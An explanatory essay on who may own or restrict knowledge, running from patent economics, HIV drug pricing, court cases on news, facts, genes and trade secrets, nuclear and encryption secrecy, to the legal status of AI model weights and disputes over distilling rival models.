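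The argument fits a poem better than a formula because a poem depends on its author's choices. Nobody else would have written Emily Dickinson's poems, but we would have the calculus from Leibniz even if Newton had never lived. A mathematician's style may show in how she arranges a proof, but the theorem is the same whoever proves it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a customer list and a new safety pin as other valuable things that show no trace of personality.

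Critics doubt that the argument establishes ownership even for poems. A writer who publishes a poem may have let go of part of herself, as people shed hair. Or her connection with the poem may entitle her only to stop others from mutilating it. In the encyclopedia's example, Mr Friday buys a painting by Crusoe, draws horns and moustaches on the figures, and hangs it in a window on a busy street. Crusoe seems to have a complaint, since passers-by will think he drew them. That complaint supports a right to be named correctly and a right against distortion, but not a right to charge for every copy. It also has little bearing on formulas, because distorting a formula only makes it incorrect.

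### Paying for discoveries

Economists and legislators more often defend patents and copyrights by pointing to their results. In *Theories of Intellectual Property*, Fisher (2001) calls this the most popular approach and says it aims to balance two effects of exclusive rights, which stimulate new inventions and works of art but also keep some of the public from enjoying them.

The American economist Kenneth Arrow gave the classic account of both effects in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). He treats invention broadly as the production of knowledge and argues that competitive markets will produce too little of it. One reason is risk. Nobody can predict whether research will succeed, and a firm can't insure itself against failure, because a payout for failure would weaken researchers' incentive to succeed. A large corporation can spread the risk over many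 small projects, but Arrow considered this an imperfect solution.

Another reason is that knowledge is hard to sell. The first buyer can copy it for almost nothing and compete with the seller. Buyers also can't judge what a piece of information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it for free. A patent only partly eases both problems. Arrow imagines that someone runs elaborate tests and finds that a certain metal resists high heat. The tests benefit everyone who then uses the metal for that purpose, another inventor who is prompted to examine related metals, and everyone who uses those metals. No patent office could trace all these benefits back to the tests. The problem is worst for basic research, because its results are useful mainly for further research.

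Once a discovery exists, letting one more person use it costs almost nothing, so the most efficient price is zero, or whatever it costs to pass the information on. But a price of zero raises no money for research, and any higher price turns away some people who would have benefited. Arrow concluded that when inventors succeed in earning money from a discovery, it is underused.

Arrow also found that a firm with a secure monopoly over a product has less reason to improve it than an outsider has. Suppose a monopolist earns 20 and a much cheaper production method would raise this to 100. The method is worth only 80 to the monopolist, who already earns 20, but an inventor who licensed it to a competitive industry could collect the full 100. If the method costs 90 to develop, only the outsider would profit from developing it. Arrow conceded that a monopolist may find it easier to keep the benefits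 of an invention, which would give it more reason to invent.

He concluded that governments or other bodies that do not seek profit should finance research, as they already did in universities, farming and medicine.

### A discovery that costs 60

To compare exclusive rights with public money, suppose a discovery costs 60 to make and nothing to copy, and three users value it at 50, 30 and 10. Together they value it at 90, so society gains 30 if someone makes the discovery and all three use it.

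With no exclusive right and no other funding, copiers offer it for nothing, the inventor expects to lose 60, and nobody makes the discovery.

With an exclusive right, the inventor picks the most profitable price. At 50 she sells to one user and takes in 50. At 30 she sells to two and takes in 60. At 10 she sells to all three and takes in 30. She therefore charges 30, which just covers her cost of 60. The two buyers value the discovery at 80 in total, so the net gain is 20. The third user goes without the discovery, although it is worth 10 to him and would have cost nothing to provide.

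With a government prize of 60 and free use afterwards, all three benefit and the net gain is 30.

| Arrangement | Who uses the discovery | Net gain |
|---|---|---|
| No exclusive right and no other funding | Nobody | 0 |
| Exclusive right, one price of 30 | The first two users | 20 |
| Exclusive right, a separate price for each user | All three | 30 |
| Prize of 60, free use | All three | 30 |

In the third row of the table, the inventor can charge each user exactly what the discovery is worth to him. Everybody then gets it, but she keeps the whole gain. To do this, she has to know what each user would pay and stop the one who paid 10 from reselling to the one who would have paid 50.

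The example also shows why a patent may be too weak an incentive. If the discovery had cost 70, no single price would have raised enough revenue to cover that cost, and an inventor who could patent it would still not have pursued it, even though its users valued it at 90.

The example so far leaves out the cost of raising the prize money. Taxes discourage some work and investment. If each unit of tax revenue costs the economy an extra 0.2 units in this way, the prize's net gain falls by 12 to 18, and the patent becomes slightly better. That rate is realistic. The economists Charles Ballard, John Shoven and John Whalley estimated in 1985 that each additional dollar of American taxes cost the economy an extra 17 to 56 cents. A prize also makes taxpayers pay for discoveries they may never use.

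The example also assumes that officials know what the discovery is worth. If they pay 60 for something that users value at 40, society loses 20, whereas an inventor who had to find buyers would probably not have pursued it. Governments can reduce this risk by setting the reward after they see how much people use the invention, a scheme that the economists Steven Shavell and Tanguy van Ypersele have studied. The inventor must then trust a future government to pay. Research grants avoid that problem, but officials have to choose between projects before anyone knows the results. Arrow worried about this too, and about contracts that reimburse researchers' costs whatever they produce.

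The example also omits some drawbacks of patents. Rival firms may each spend the 60 in a race to be first, and courts and lawyers are expensive. The excluded third user might be a researcher who would have used the discovery to make the next one.

Finally, the example assumes that copying is instant. Michele Boldrin and David Levine, two economists who want to abolish patents and copyright, deny this in *Against Intellectual Monopoly* (2008). They argue that inventors can usually earn enough by being first to market, keeping some details secret and selling related services. In the example, an inventor who could sell to the first two users before any copies appeared would need neither a patent nor a prize. Their best-known case is James Watt, whose British steam engine patent ran from 1769 to 1800. According to Boldrin and Levine, Britain added about 750 horsepower of steam engines a year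 under the patent, and more than 4,000 a year in the three decades after it expired. The comparison is suggestive, but Britain was industrialising rapidly and would probably have installed more engines after 1800 anyway.

The wider evidence is mixed. The economist Fritz Machlup wrote in 1958 that no economist could say with certainty whether the patent system was a net benefit to society, though he did not recommend abolishing it. The economic historian Petra Moser has observed that inventors in countries without patent laws depended on secrecy and a head start, so research may have been most attractive in industries where secrets were easy to keep. This suggests that patents affect what people invent as well as how much. The case for patents is strongest where research is expensive and copying is easy, and medicines are the standard example.

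### HIV medicines around 2001

By 1996 doctors knew that a combination of three antiretroviral drugs could keep people with HIV alive for many years. In 2000 a year's treatment cost roughly $10,000 to $15,000 in rich countries. In February 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a three-drug combination to the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières for $350 per patient a year, and to governments for $600. Cipla could do this legally because India then granted patents on ways of making medicines but not on the medicines themselves. As more companies began selling generic copies and orders grew, the price of the cheapest combinations fell below $100 a year within about a decade.

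Competition caused only part of the fall from the rich-country price. The patent holders had started offering discounts in a few African countries in 2000, to about $1,000 a year or more, and they cut their prices again after Cipla's offer.

The World Health Organization estimated in 2002 that about six million people in developing countries needed AIDS drugs and about 230,000 were receiving them. About half of those receiving them lived in Brazil, where the government provided the drugs free and made some of them itself. Close to two million people a year were dying of AIDS, most of them in sub-Saharan Africa.

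Moore's baseline leads to an uncomfortable conclusion here, since a patient in Zambia in 2001 was no worse off than before anyone had discovered the drugs. But by then a factory in India was ready to supply them at a price that patients, or a charity, could pay. A patent that kept those pills out of a country would deprive patients there of that treatment.

The drug companies replied that patents had paid for the research, and that without them there would be no new medicines to copy. In 2001 the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development, a research group with some industry funding, put the average cost of bringing a new drug to market at $802 million. About half of that was the return investors could have earned elsewhere. Consumer groups disputed the estimate, but even at a quarter of that cost, no company could have recovered its spending by selling at Cipla's prices everywhere.

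That is a good argument for patents in rich countries but a much weaker one for high prices in Africa, which accounted for only about 1 per cent of the industry's sales. Companies had more reason to fear that cheap pills would be resold in rich countries, as in the example with three users, or that governments there would demand the African price. Public money had also paid for some of the early research. Jerome Horwitz first made AZT in 1964 with American government funding. Companies paid for much of the later development of AZT, which became the first approved HIV drug.

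The industry also denied that patents were the main obstacle. Amir Attaran and Lee Gillespie-White, in *Do Patents for Antiretroviral Drugs Constrain Access to AIDS Treatment in Africa?* (2001), checked 15 drugs in 53 African countries and found patents in only about a fifth of the possible cases. They blamed poverty and a lack of foreign aid. But South Africa, which had more infected people than any other country, had patents on most of the drugs. Attaran and Gillespie-White were right, though, that many governments could not afford even $350, since some spent less than $10 per person a year on health.

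Treatment spread quickly only after foreign donors began paying for it on a large scale, in about 2003. They bought mostly Indian generics. A million dollars would treat 100 people for a year at $10,000 each, or more than 2,800 at $350. Companies kept developing new HIV drugs and selling them under patent in rich countries, which suggests they could fund research without charging rich-country prices in the poorest ones.

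## What knowledge do law and states let anyone keep from others?

A patent on an HIV drug let its owner stop other companies from making the pills, but chemists could still read and teach how the drug works. American courts usually refuse to let anyone own a fact, a formula or a part of nature, but they enforce narrower rights, such as those over the wording of a report or a promise to keep a secret. Governments have sometimes gone further, especially about nuclear weapons, and forbidden people to share what they had worked out for themselves.

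### News, telephone numbers, formulas and genes

During the First World War the Associated Press (AP), a cooperative of about 950 American newspapers, spent roughly $3.5 million a year gathering news. Its rival, the International News Service (INS), supplied about 400 papers. Britain and France barred INS from their telegraph cables in 1916 because they disliked its war coverage. INS staff read AP's stories in early editions and on public bulletin boards in eastern cities, then telegraphed them west. Because of the time difference, INS's customers there could print the news as early as AP's members.

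AP sued INS, a competing news agency, and won in the U.S. Supreme Court in *International News Service v. The Associated Press* (1918). The majority agreed that nobody could own the news as against the public, so anyone who bought a newspaper could tell others what was in it. But it treated fresh news as "quasi-property" between competing agencies, so INS could not sell AP's stories while they still had commercial value as news. INS could still send its own reporters to the same events and use AP's stories as tips for its own investigations.

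Justice Louis Brandeis dissented. He wrote that property requires a legal right to exclude others, and that a product of the mind doesn't gain this right just because it cost money to make and other people would pay for it. He thought knowledge and ideas generally become "free as the air to common use" once their holder voluntarily shares them. Patents and copyright are exceptions that legislators or courts have made for reasons of public policy. Brandeis also pointed out that the law often lets a business profit from a rival's efforts, as when a second shop follows the first into a new market.

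Brandeis lost, but later law moved toward his view. In 1938 the Supreme Court abolished the kind of judge-made federal law that the AP ruling rested on. *Copyright and a Free Press* (Greenberg, 2018) traces the "hot news" doctrine to the AP case. The doctrine survives only in a few states and in a narrow form.

AP's strongest argument was that it did the work, which is also Locke's argument for property. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument for copyright in facts in *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991). Rural, a telephone company in Kansas, had to publish a directory of its customers every year. Feist, which published a directory for a much larger area, asked to license Rural's listings and copied them when Rural refused. The Court ruled that copyright requires originality, however much effort a work took, and that an alphabetical list of names and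 numbers has none. Rural kept its copyright in the directory's foreword and in original parts of its yellow pages, but anyone could reuse the names, towns and numbers.

Since 1996 the European Union has given people who invest substantially in a database a 15-year right to stop others from extracting large parts of it. A competitor may still collect the same facts independently.

Formulas raised the same question in patent law. In *Gottschalk v. Benson* (1972), two researchers at Bell Labs wanted a patent on a method for converting numbers from a code that represents each decimal digit separately into ordinary binary. The number 53, for example, is 0101 0011 in the first code and 110101 in ordinary binary. The Supreme Court refused the patent, which left every programmer free to use the method. Because the method was useful only on digital computers, a patent on using it there would in practice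 have been a patent on the algorithm.

The Court did not rule out all patents on software. In 1981 it allowed one on a process for curing rubber in which a computer used a well-known equation to decide when to open the mould. The patent covered only that process, so anyone could still use the equation for any other purpose.

The company Myriad Genetics located and sequenced two human genes in which some mutations raise a woman's risk of breast cancer from about 12 per cent to between 50 and 80 per cent. Its patents covered the genes once they were isolated from the body. Laboratories had to isolate the genes to test a patient, and Myriad used the patents to stop others from offering tests. In *Association for Molecular Pathology v. Myriad Genetics* (2013), the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Myriad could not patent the natural genes, because it had found something important but had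 not created it. The company could patent synthetic versions that leave out some stretches of the natural DNA. Rival laboratories announced their own tests within hours of the ruling.

Those laboratories still lacked Myriad's database, which showed which of the many possible mutations were dangerous. Myriad had built it up over years of testing patients and kept much of it secret, and the ruling did not oblige the company to share it.

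### Why an honest rival may use a trade secret

A laboratory that tested enough patients could assemble the same information, and Myriad would have no legal claim against it. Brandeis cited an earlier ruling that a trade secret is open to anyone "who fairly, by analysis and experiment, discovers it". The law forbids bad ways of getting the information, such as theft, bribery or breaking a promise, and an independent discoverer has done none of these.

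The Supreme Court explained this limit in *Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron Corp.* (1974). A chemical company had spent more than $1 million and about 17 years learning to grow very large crystals for detecting radiation. Several employees who had signed secrecy agreements left for a new competitor, which grew a crystal of the same size within months. The Court let the chemical company enforce its trade secrets under state law. It reasoned that this would not undermine federal patent law because trade secret law gives much weaker protection than a patent. It compared a patent to a barrier and trade secret law to a sieve, because others can still acquire a trade secret by honest means.

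If trade secret law also stopped people from using what they had discovered independently, few inventors would want patents, because they could shut out rivals forever without publishing anything. It would also be unfair to competitors, who can read a patent to learn what to avoid but cannot look up a secret.

### Knowledge that is secret from the start

Nuclear secrecy began with scientists. Before the United States entered the Second World War, the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded colleagues to hold back papers that might help Germany build an atomic bomb. One of these papers reported that a certain material would work well in a reactor, according to a government history quoted in *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025). German scientists made similar measurements but got them wrong, so they turned to another material, which they could never get enough of.

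After the war Congress made secrecy compulsory through the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a category called "restricted data" for information about making and using atomic weapons and producing the material for them. A new Act in 1954 opened civil nuclear power to private companies but kept the category. Unlike ordinary government information, restricted data is secret without an official having to classify it, so lawyers call it "born secret". Mark and Scher point out that it need not come from the government. On a literal reading, a new bomb design that a physicist worked out alone at home would be a state secret as soon as she finished it.

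The 1946 Act transferred all fissionable material in the country to a government commission, and private companies could not own any until 1964, but Congress did not take ownership of knowledge such as the physicist's design in the same way. The Act banned patents on inventions useful only for atomic weapons and promised compensation to anyone whose existing patent it cancelled, which suggests that Congress regarded those inventions as belonging to the patent holders. The physicist could go on thinking about her design, but she would commit a crime if she passed it on intending to help a foreign country, or with reason to believe that it would.

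This power to forbid the spread of knowledge was in one respect stronger than a patent, because a patent holder can stop an independent inventor from making the device but not from describing it. But the law gave the United States no claim against Soviet physicists who made the same discoveries. If the core of ownership is the right to exclude, the government had part of that right, but only over people within its legal reach.

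The main court test came in 1979, when the government asked a federal court to stop *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, from publishing an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said he had pieced the information together from public sources and interviews, and he wanted to show that secrecy was preventing public debate about nuclear weapons. Eight years earlier, the Supreme Court had refused a similar request to block publication of the Pentagon Papers, a leaked military history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met the heavy burden such a ban requires. One justice described that burden as proof of "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

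In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), the district judge found that the government had met the burden. He accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but he thought the article might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. The magazine appealed. About six months after the ban began, a small newspaper in the same state printed a letter that contained much of the disputed information. The government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* published the article. No higher court has decided whether Congress can make a private citizen's ideas secret from the moment they arise.

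### Nuclear secrets and nuclear material

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the American bombs fell on Japan. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American project, had expected the Soviets to take up to 20 years. Three weeks after the test, an American intelligence report still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb.

The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the American design, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed it. But the historian David Holloway concluded in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage. On that estimate, even perfect secrecy would have gained the United States only another two or three years. Soviet scientists already knew the basic physics, and after August 1945 they knew that a bomb would work.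 Holloway thought that a shortage of uranium had held them back as much as any other obstacle.

An American experiment more directly separated the knowledge needed to build a nuclear bomb from the material. In 1964, a government weapons laboratory in California asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb using only published sources. Within about three years, they had a design that experts thought would work. They lacked the material to build it, as did almost everyone else who could have read the same sources.

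Only nine countries have nuclear weapons more than 80 years after the first test, although physics students everywhere learn the underlying science. Some governments stayed out by choice or because an ally protected them, so controls on nuclear material explain only part of this. But material is easier to control than knowledge, because it takes large plants to produce and inspectors can weigh it. South Africa had dismantled its six bombs by 1991, and international inspectors could check its records of how much uranium it had made and where that uranium was. They could not remove the engineers' know-how, and did not need to. The Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control, also centred on material and the plants that produce it.

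### Encryption and the Bernstein case

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. It requires only a method and a computer, so a government that wants to restrict it has to restrict information. But keeping a method secret does not stop others from discovering it. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, invented a way for two people to communicate securely without first sharing a secret key, and the agency kept it secret. Three researchers in the United States discovered the same method independently in 1977, published it and obtained an American patent on systems that used it. GCHQ did not reveal until 1997 that Cocks had invented it first. Like the holder of a trade secret, the agency had no claim against people who discovered the method independently.

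The United States tried to keep strong encryption from other countries by treating the software as a munition. In 1994 the State Department let a printed book of encryption programs leave the country but refused to allow the export of the same programs on a disk. A foreign buyer of the book had to type or scan the programs before a computer could run them.

*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) describes the lawsuit that did most to discredit these controls. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department refused him permission to publish it or a paper explaining it. He needed a licence to post the program online or to teach it to a class that included foreign students, although the government did not claim to own it and he could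 use it as he liked.

Bernstein argued that the licence requirement violated the First Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that protects freedom of speech. A federal appeals court agreed in 1999. It held that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to express ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. It made no ruling on object code, the string of ones and zeros that a machine runs. The court then withdrew its decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case. Before the rehearing, the government relaxed the export rules and allowed Bernstein to post his work.

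The withdrawn decision has no legal force, but other courts have followed its reasoning. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs was speech, but upheld an order barring a website from posting it because the order targeted what the code did rather than any idea it expressed.

### Is publishing model weights speech?

American officials have repeatedly considered restricting the publication of model weights, so it matters whether the First Amendment protects it. In January 2025 the government created its first export control on weights. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but as *The Open Weight Paradox* points out, it exempted most weights. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, according to *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay on the separate June 2026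 export order, which concerned online access to two models. In July 2026, *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) reported that the administration had considered limiting open-weight models and that most of the AI industry had signed a letter against the idea.

Rozenshtein thinks publishing weights is generally not speech. A programmer can read source code and understand the author's idea, but even an expert learns almost nothing from reading a model's billions of numbers. People use weights mainly to make a computer do something, so in his view they resemble object code. He also rejects the argument that weights are speech because they teach people about AI. Borrowing an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, he notes that handing someone a padlock is a good way to explain how it works, but that does not make every padlock speech. In *Securing the Weights*,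 Trevino and Nikolich (2026) also classify sharing weights as conduct rather than speech. Mark and Scher agree about weights but expect courts to protect the training algorithms that engineers write and discuss.

On the other side, EFF, the digital rights group that represented Bernstein, argues that restrictions on access to AI models raise the same constitutional concerns as the encryption controls. Blackman (2020), in *The Right to Code and Share Arms*, argues that the First Amendment protects data in general, including files for 3D-printed guns. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, focuses on outputs, arguing that Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source and that AI companies make protected choices when they decide how a model should behave.

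The fact that people can't read model weights doesn't settle the matter. People can't read a music file either, and a government couldn't justify banning a song by saying that the file is only numbers. Rozenshtein grants that a ban on weights might violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model, just as a ban on selling a video game would, but he replies that most people use AI online and never need the weights. That reply was stronger in 2024. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) reports that open-weight models are surging in popularity. Anyone who wants to use a model without its developer's permission also needs the weights, because online access depends on that permission.

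Even if weights are speech, the government could sometimes restrict them. What it would have to prove depends on how a court classified the restriction.

| How a court sees the rule | What the government must show | An earlier example |
|---|---|---|
| It regulates conduct, not speech | A reasonable link to a legitimate aim | Ordinary safety rules for machines |
| It limits speech, but not because of the message | An important interest, and a rule not much broader than necessary | The DVD program in *Corley*: restriction upheld |
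| It limits speech because of the message | A compelling interest and a narrow rule | A ban on training terrorist groups, even in peaceful skills (2010): upheld |
| It bans a particular publication in advance | Direct, immediate and irreparable harm | The Pentagon Papers (1971): the government lost |

Mark and Scher think courts would probably accept a licensing system for powerful models if it had clear standards, quick decisions and a right of appeal to a judge, and required the government to justify each refusal. Thorlin (2026) is less optimistic, and concludes in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent rulings leave the federal government few ways to regulate open-weight models. Vagle considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system anyway.

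Developers lose control of weights once they publish them, as Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. A court order after publication would come too late, as it would have for the hydrogen bomb article once the newspaper had printed the letter. An effective rule would therefore have to stop publication in advance, and if weights are speech, that is the kind of restriction American courts are least willing to allow.

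## Who owns an AI model and what it discovers?

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own guarded servers can control them whether or not it owns them. Ownership matters more once someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them with conditions attached. It also matters when a rival learns from the model's answers without access to the weights, and when the model finds something valuable, such as a proof or a drug.

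### Copyright, patents and databases

Copyright protects what a human author expresses. The engineers who train a model choose its data, structure and training method, but they do not choose the value of each weight. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, compare the engineers to people who prompt an AI system to make pictures. The US Copyright Office likens such prompts to instructions for a commissioned artist. A customer who describes the painting she wants does not become its author, and the engineers have, if anything, less control over each weight than she has over the painting.

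Copyright also excludes methods of operation, and weights are useful only for what they make a computer do. The best argument for protecting weights anyway is that courts protect object code, which hardly anyone can read. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code, unlike weights, is a translation of a program that a person wrote. By mid-2026 no American court had squarely recognised copyright in weights, according to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers.

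A developer could argue instead that the weights are a compressed version of a dataset it compiled. American law protects an original selection of material, but downloading everything available on the internet involves little selection. The argument would also help the writers who are suing AI companies. As *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) explains, if people can extract a passage that a model has memorised, the weights must encode that passage in some form. If that encoding counts as a copy, creating or downloading the model infringes the writer's copyright unless an exception such as fair use applies. A novelist whose book the model memorised might therefore have a better copyright claim over part of the weights than the company that trained the model.

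Patents don't fit much better. American law does not treat bare numbers as patentable. A developer can patent a specific improvement in how models train or run, but it must then publish the improvement, and the patent would not cover the weights.

The European Union's 15-year database right looks more promising, because it protects investment and does not require an author. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* argues that weights could qualify. A database must consist of independent items that people can look up separately, and a single weight means nothing to a human reader. But the EU's highest court has accepted a topographical map as a database, so the definition is broad. A more serious obstacle is that the right covers money spent on collecting existing material, and training seems to create new material. The article argues that training could count as organising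 information already in the data. Even if a court agreed, only makers based in the EU can hold the right, which would exclude American and Chinese developers.

Firms therefore rely on secrecy and contracts. Model weights easily qualify as trade secrets under American law, because they are valuable to a developer only while rivals lack them, and developers guard them carefully. The law would not stop a competitor from training an equally good model from scratch.

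### What an open-weight licence can bind

A developer that publishes its weights can no longer protect them as a secret and has only its licence to rely on. Normally a licence permits something that the law would otherwise forbid. Free software licences work this way. The programmer holds copyright in the code, so anyone who copies it without following the licence's conditions infringes. If nobody holds copyright in the weights, a user needs no permission to copy them, and the licence is at most a contract with the people who accepted it.

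Suppose a licence forbids using a model to train competing models. Ana clicks "I agree", downloads the file and posts it on another site, where Ben finds it. The developer may have a claim against Ana, but Ben has not agreed to anything. Henderson and Lemley report that people regularly re-upload models with the licence changed or missing.

Even the claim against Ana is uncertain. Courts in some parts of the United States won't enforce a contract that forbids copying something copyright law lets people copy. Judges are also suspicious of terms that restrict competition. When Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2024, no developer had gone to court for damages or an injunction over a breach of its terms, although some breaches were obvious grounds for a suit. The licences of open image models such as Stable Diffusion generally prohibit making sexual images of people without their consent, but many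 users made them anyway. The San Francisco City Attorney, rather than a developer, sued the owners of websites that misused open models in this way.

Licences still matter to companies that want to stay out of court. *Unlocking the Weights*, the law firm Cooley's advice to businesses, recommends checking the licence first, because it may limit commercial use, require attribution or forbid training a competing model. Large companies will probably comply, but the rules against misuse are mainly aimed at anonymous abusers, who probably won't.

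### Learning from a model's answers

In distillation, engineers train a "student" model on answers from a "teacher" model. Companies routinely distil their own models to make versions that are smaller and cheaper to run, but the dispute is about distilling someone else's model.

The student can score close to the teacher on a standard test and still be much less able to recover when something goes wrong. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that imitation works badly over long tasks. A student that has seen only good solutions may make a small mistake, land in a situation none of its examples covered, and then make worse mistakes.

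Those who think distillation is lawful compare it to reverse engineering. American trade secret law lets a company buy a rival's product, take it apart and build a competitor. *You wouldn't steal a car or clone Claude* points out that European law also allows some reverse engineering. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* cites two American cases in which companies copied Sega's and Sony's game software to learn how to make compatible products. The courts allowed it because the companies wanted the software's functions rather than its expression. A distiller sees less than those companies did, because he gets only the model's answers, not its code. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, adds that it is hard to call those answers secret when anyone with an account can get them.

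Tishler (2026) sets out the opposing argument in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*. Someone who sells a machine hands over all of it, whereas an AI developer sells answers and deliberately keeps the model. On this view, the secret is everything the model learned in training, and a distiller uses a vast number of queries to extract what the developer chose to withhold.

Tishler's main precedent is *Compulife v. Newman* (2020). The defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. Anyone could look up one quote, but the appeals court said harvesting so many might be an improper way to obtain the database behind them. It compared the harvesting to photographing a secret from the air.

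*Compulife* is an imperfect precedent for distillation. Collecting enough quotes can reproduce a large part of an insurance database, but collecting a model's answers, however many, does not reproduce its weights, and the student model ends up with different ones. Sokhansanj points out that the defendants in *Compulife* were also accused of copying software code. As of May 2026, Tishler knew of no published decision on distillation itself.

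Developers have a better chance under contract law. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models. OpenEvidence, which makes an AI tool for doctors, sued over an alleged attempt to extract confidential information from the tool with crafted prompts. According to Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models*, the company dropped its trade secret and copyright claims, but its contract claims survived a motion to dismiss. However, a contract binds only the parties to it, so if a customer posts a model's answers online, a third party who trains on them has not breached the contract.

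The way a distiller gets access may also be illegal. Violating a website's terms is generally not enough alone to be a crime under the main American computer fraud law, but Sokhansanj thinks a distiller could be liable for returning under a false name after the developer has cut him off.

### Washington's accusation and Beijing's reply

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies accepted that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but objected to its scale and to the use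 of proxy services to evade regional bans and terms of use. They also said that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy and the Chinese government probably knew about it.

In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in China's state-run *Global Times*, Chen and Li (2026) complained that the agencies provided no evidence. The agencies did name models and dates in their advisory. They said that DeepSeek distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list puzzlingly includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic didn't release until the end of September 2025.

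In February 2026, Anthropic had published more specific figures, counting about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed about 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only 150,000 to DeepSeek. Sokhansanj points out that DeepSeek still makes some of China's most powerful models, which is a reason to doubt that distillation explains their quality. However, DeepSeek may have taken more from other American companies.

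China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 9 September. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique and said American companies had distilled Chinese models too. It also promised countermeasures if the US government acted against Chinese firms. In the full Chinese text, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) added that some American companies abuse their market position by putting broad regional restrictions in their user agreements. American companies do distil one another's models. Elon Musk admitted in court in 2026 that xAI, his company, had "partly" distilled OpenAI's.

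In November Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, which AsiaOne carried as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Reuters found that distillation had spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model. They described this in a paper, so they evidently saw no need to hide it. They also warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work.

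The government documents encouraged distillation but contained no instruction for companies to distil American models. Reuters wrote that distillation is not illegal and cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside better engineering and data. American officials had raised distillation at talks in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

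### Are the developers inconsistent?

AI developers trained their models on other people's books, articles and websites, mostly without asking, and now object when others train on their models' answers. We should look at how the law treats each practice before calling this a double standard.

In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled on whether training AI models on copyrighted books was fair use. Fair use is the American rule that allows some copying without permission, depending largely on what the copy is for and whether it harms the market for the original. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge held that training on lawfully acquired books was fair because it put them to a very different use. But Anthropic had also downloaded pirated books to build a permanent library, and he held that this was not fair. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for about $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000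 a book. Meta won *Kadrey v. Meta*, but the judge warned that AI models could flood the market with works that compete with the originals.

In September 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against ROSS Intelligence, an AI start-up that has since closed. ROSS had trained a legal search tool on headnotes, the short summaries of points of law that editors write for Thomson Reuters's Westlaw service. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), Judge Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Unlike the telephone listings in *Feist*, the headnotes had a creative spark, and ROSS had used them for a very similar purpose in order to compete directly with Westlaw. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed this was not a generative AI case, although copyright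 lawyers expect its reasoning to come up in those cases very soon.

| | Training on books and websites | Distilling a rival's model |
|---|---|---|
| Does copyright protect the material? | Usually | Usually not |
| Did the learner agree not to train on it? | Not with most books, though some websites forbid it | Usually, on opening an account |
| What unlawful access do the owners complain of? | Pirated copies | False accounts and disguised locations |
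| Does the new product compete with the source? | Sometimes, and courts disagree about how much this matters | Usually |

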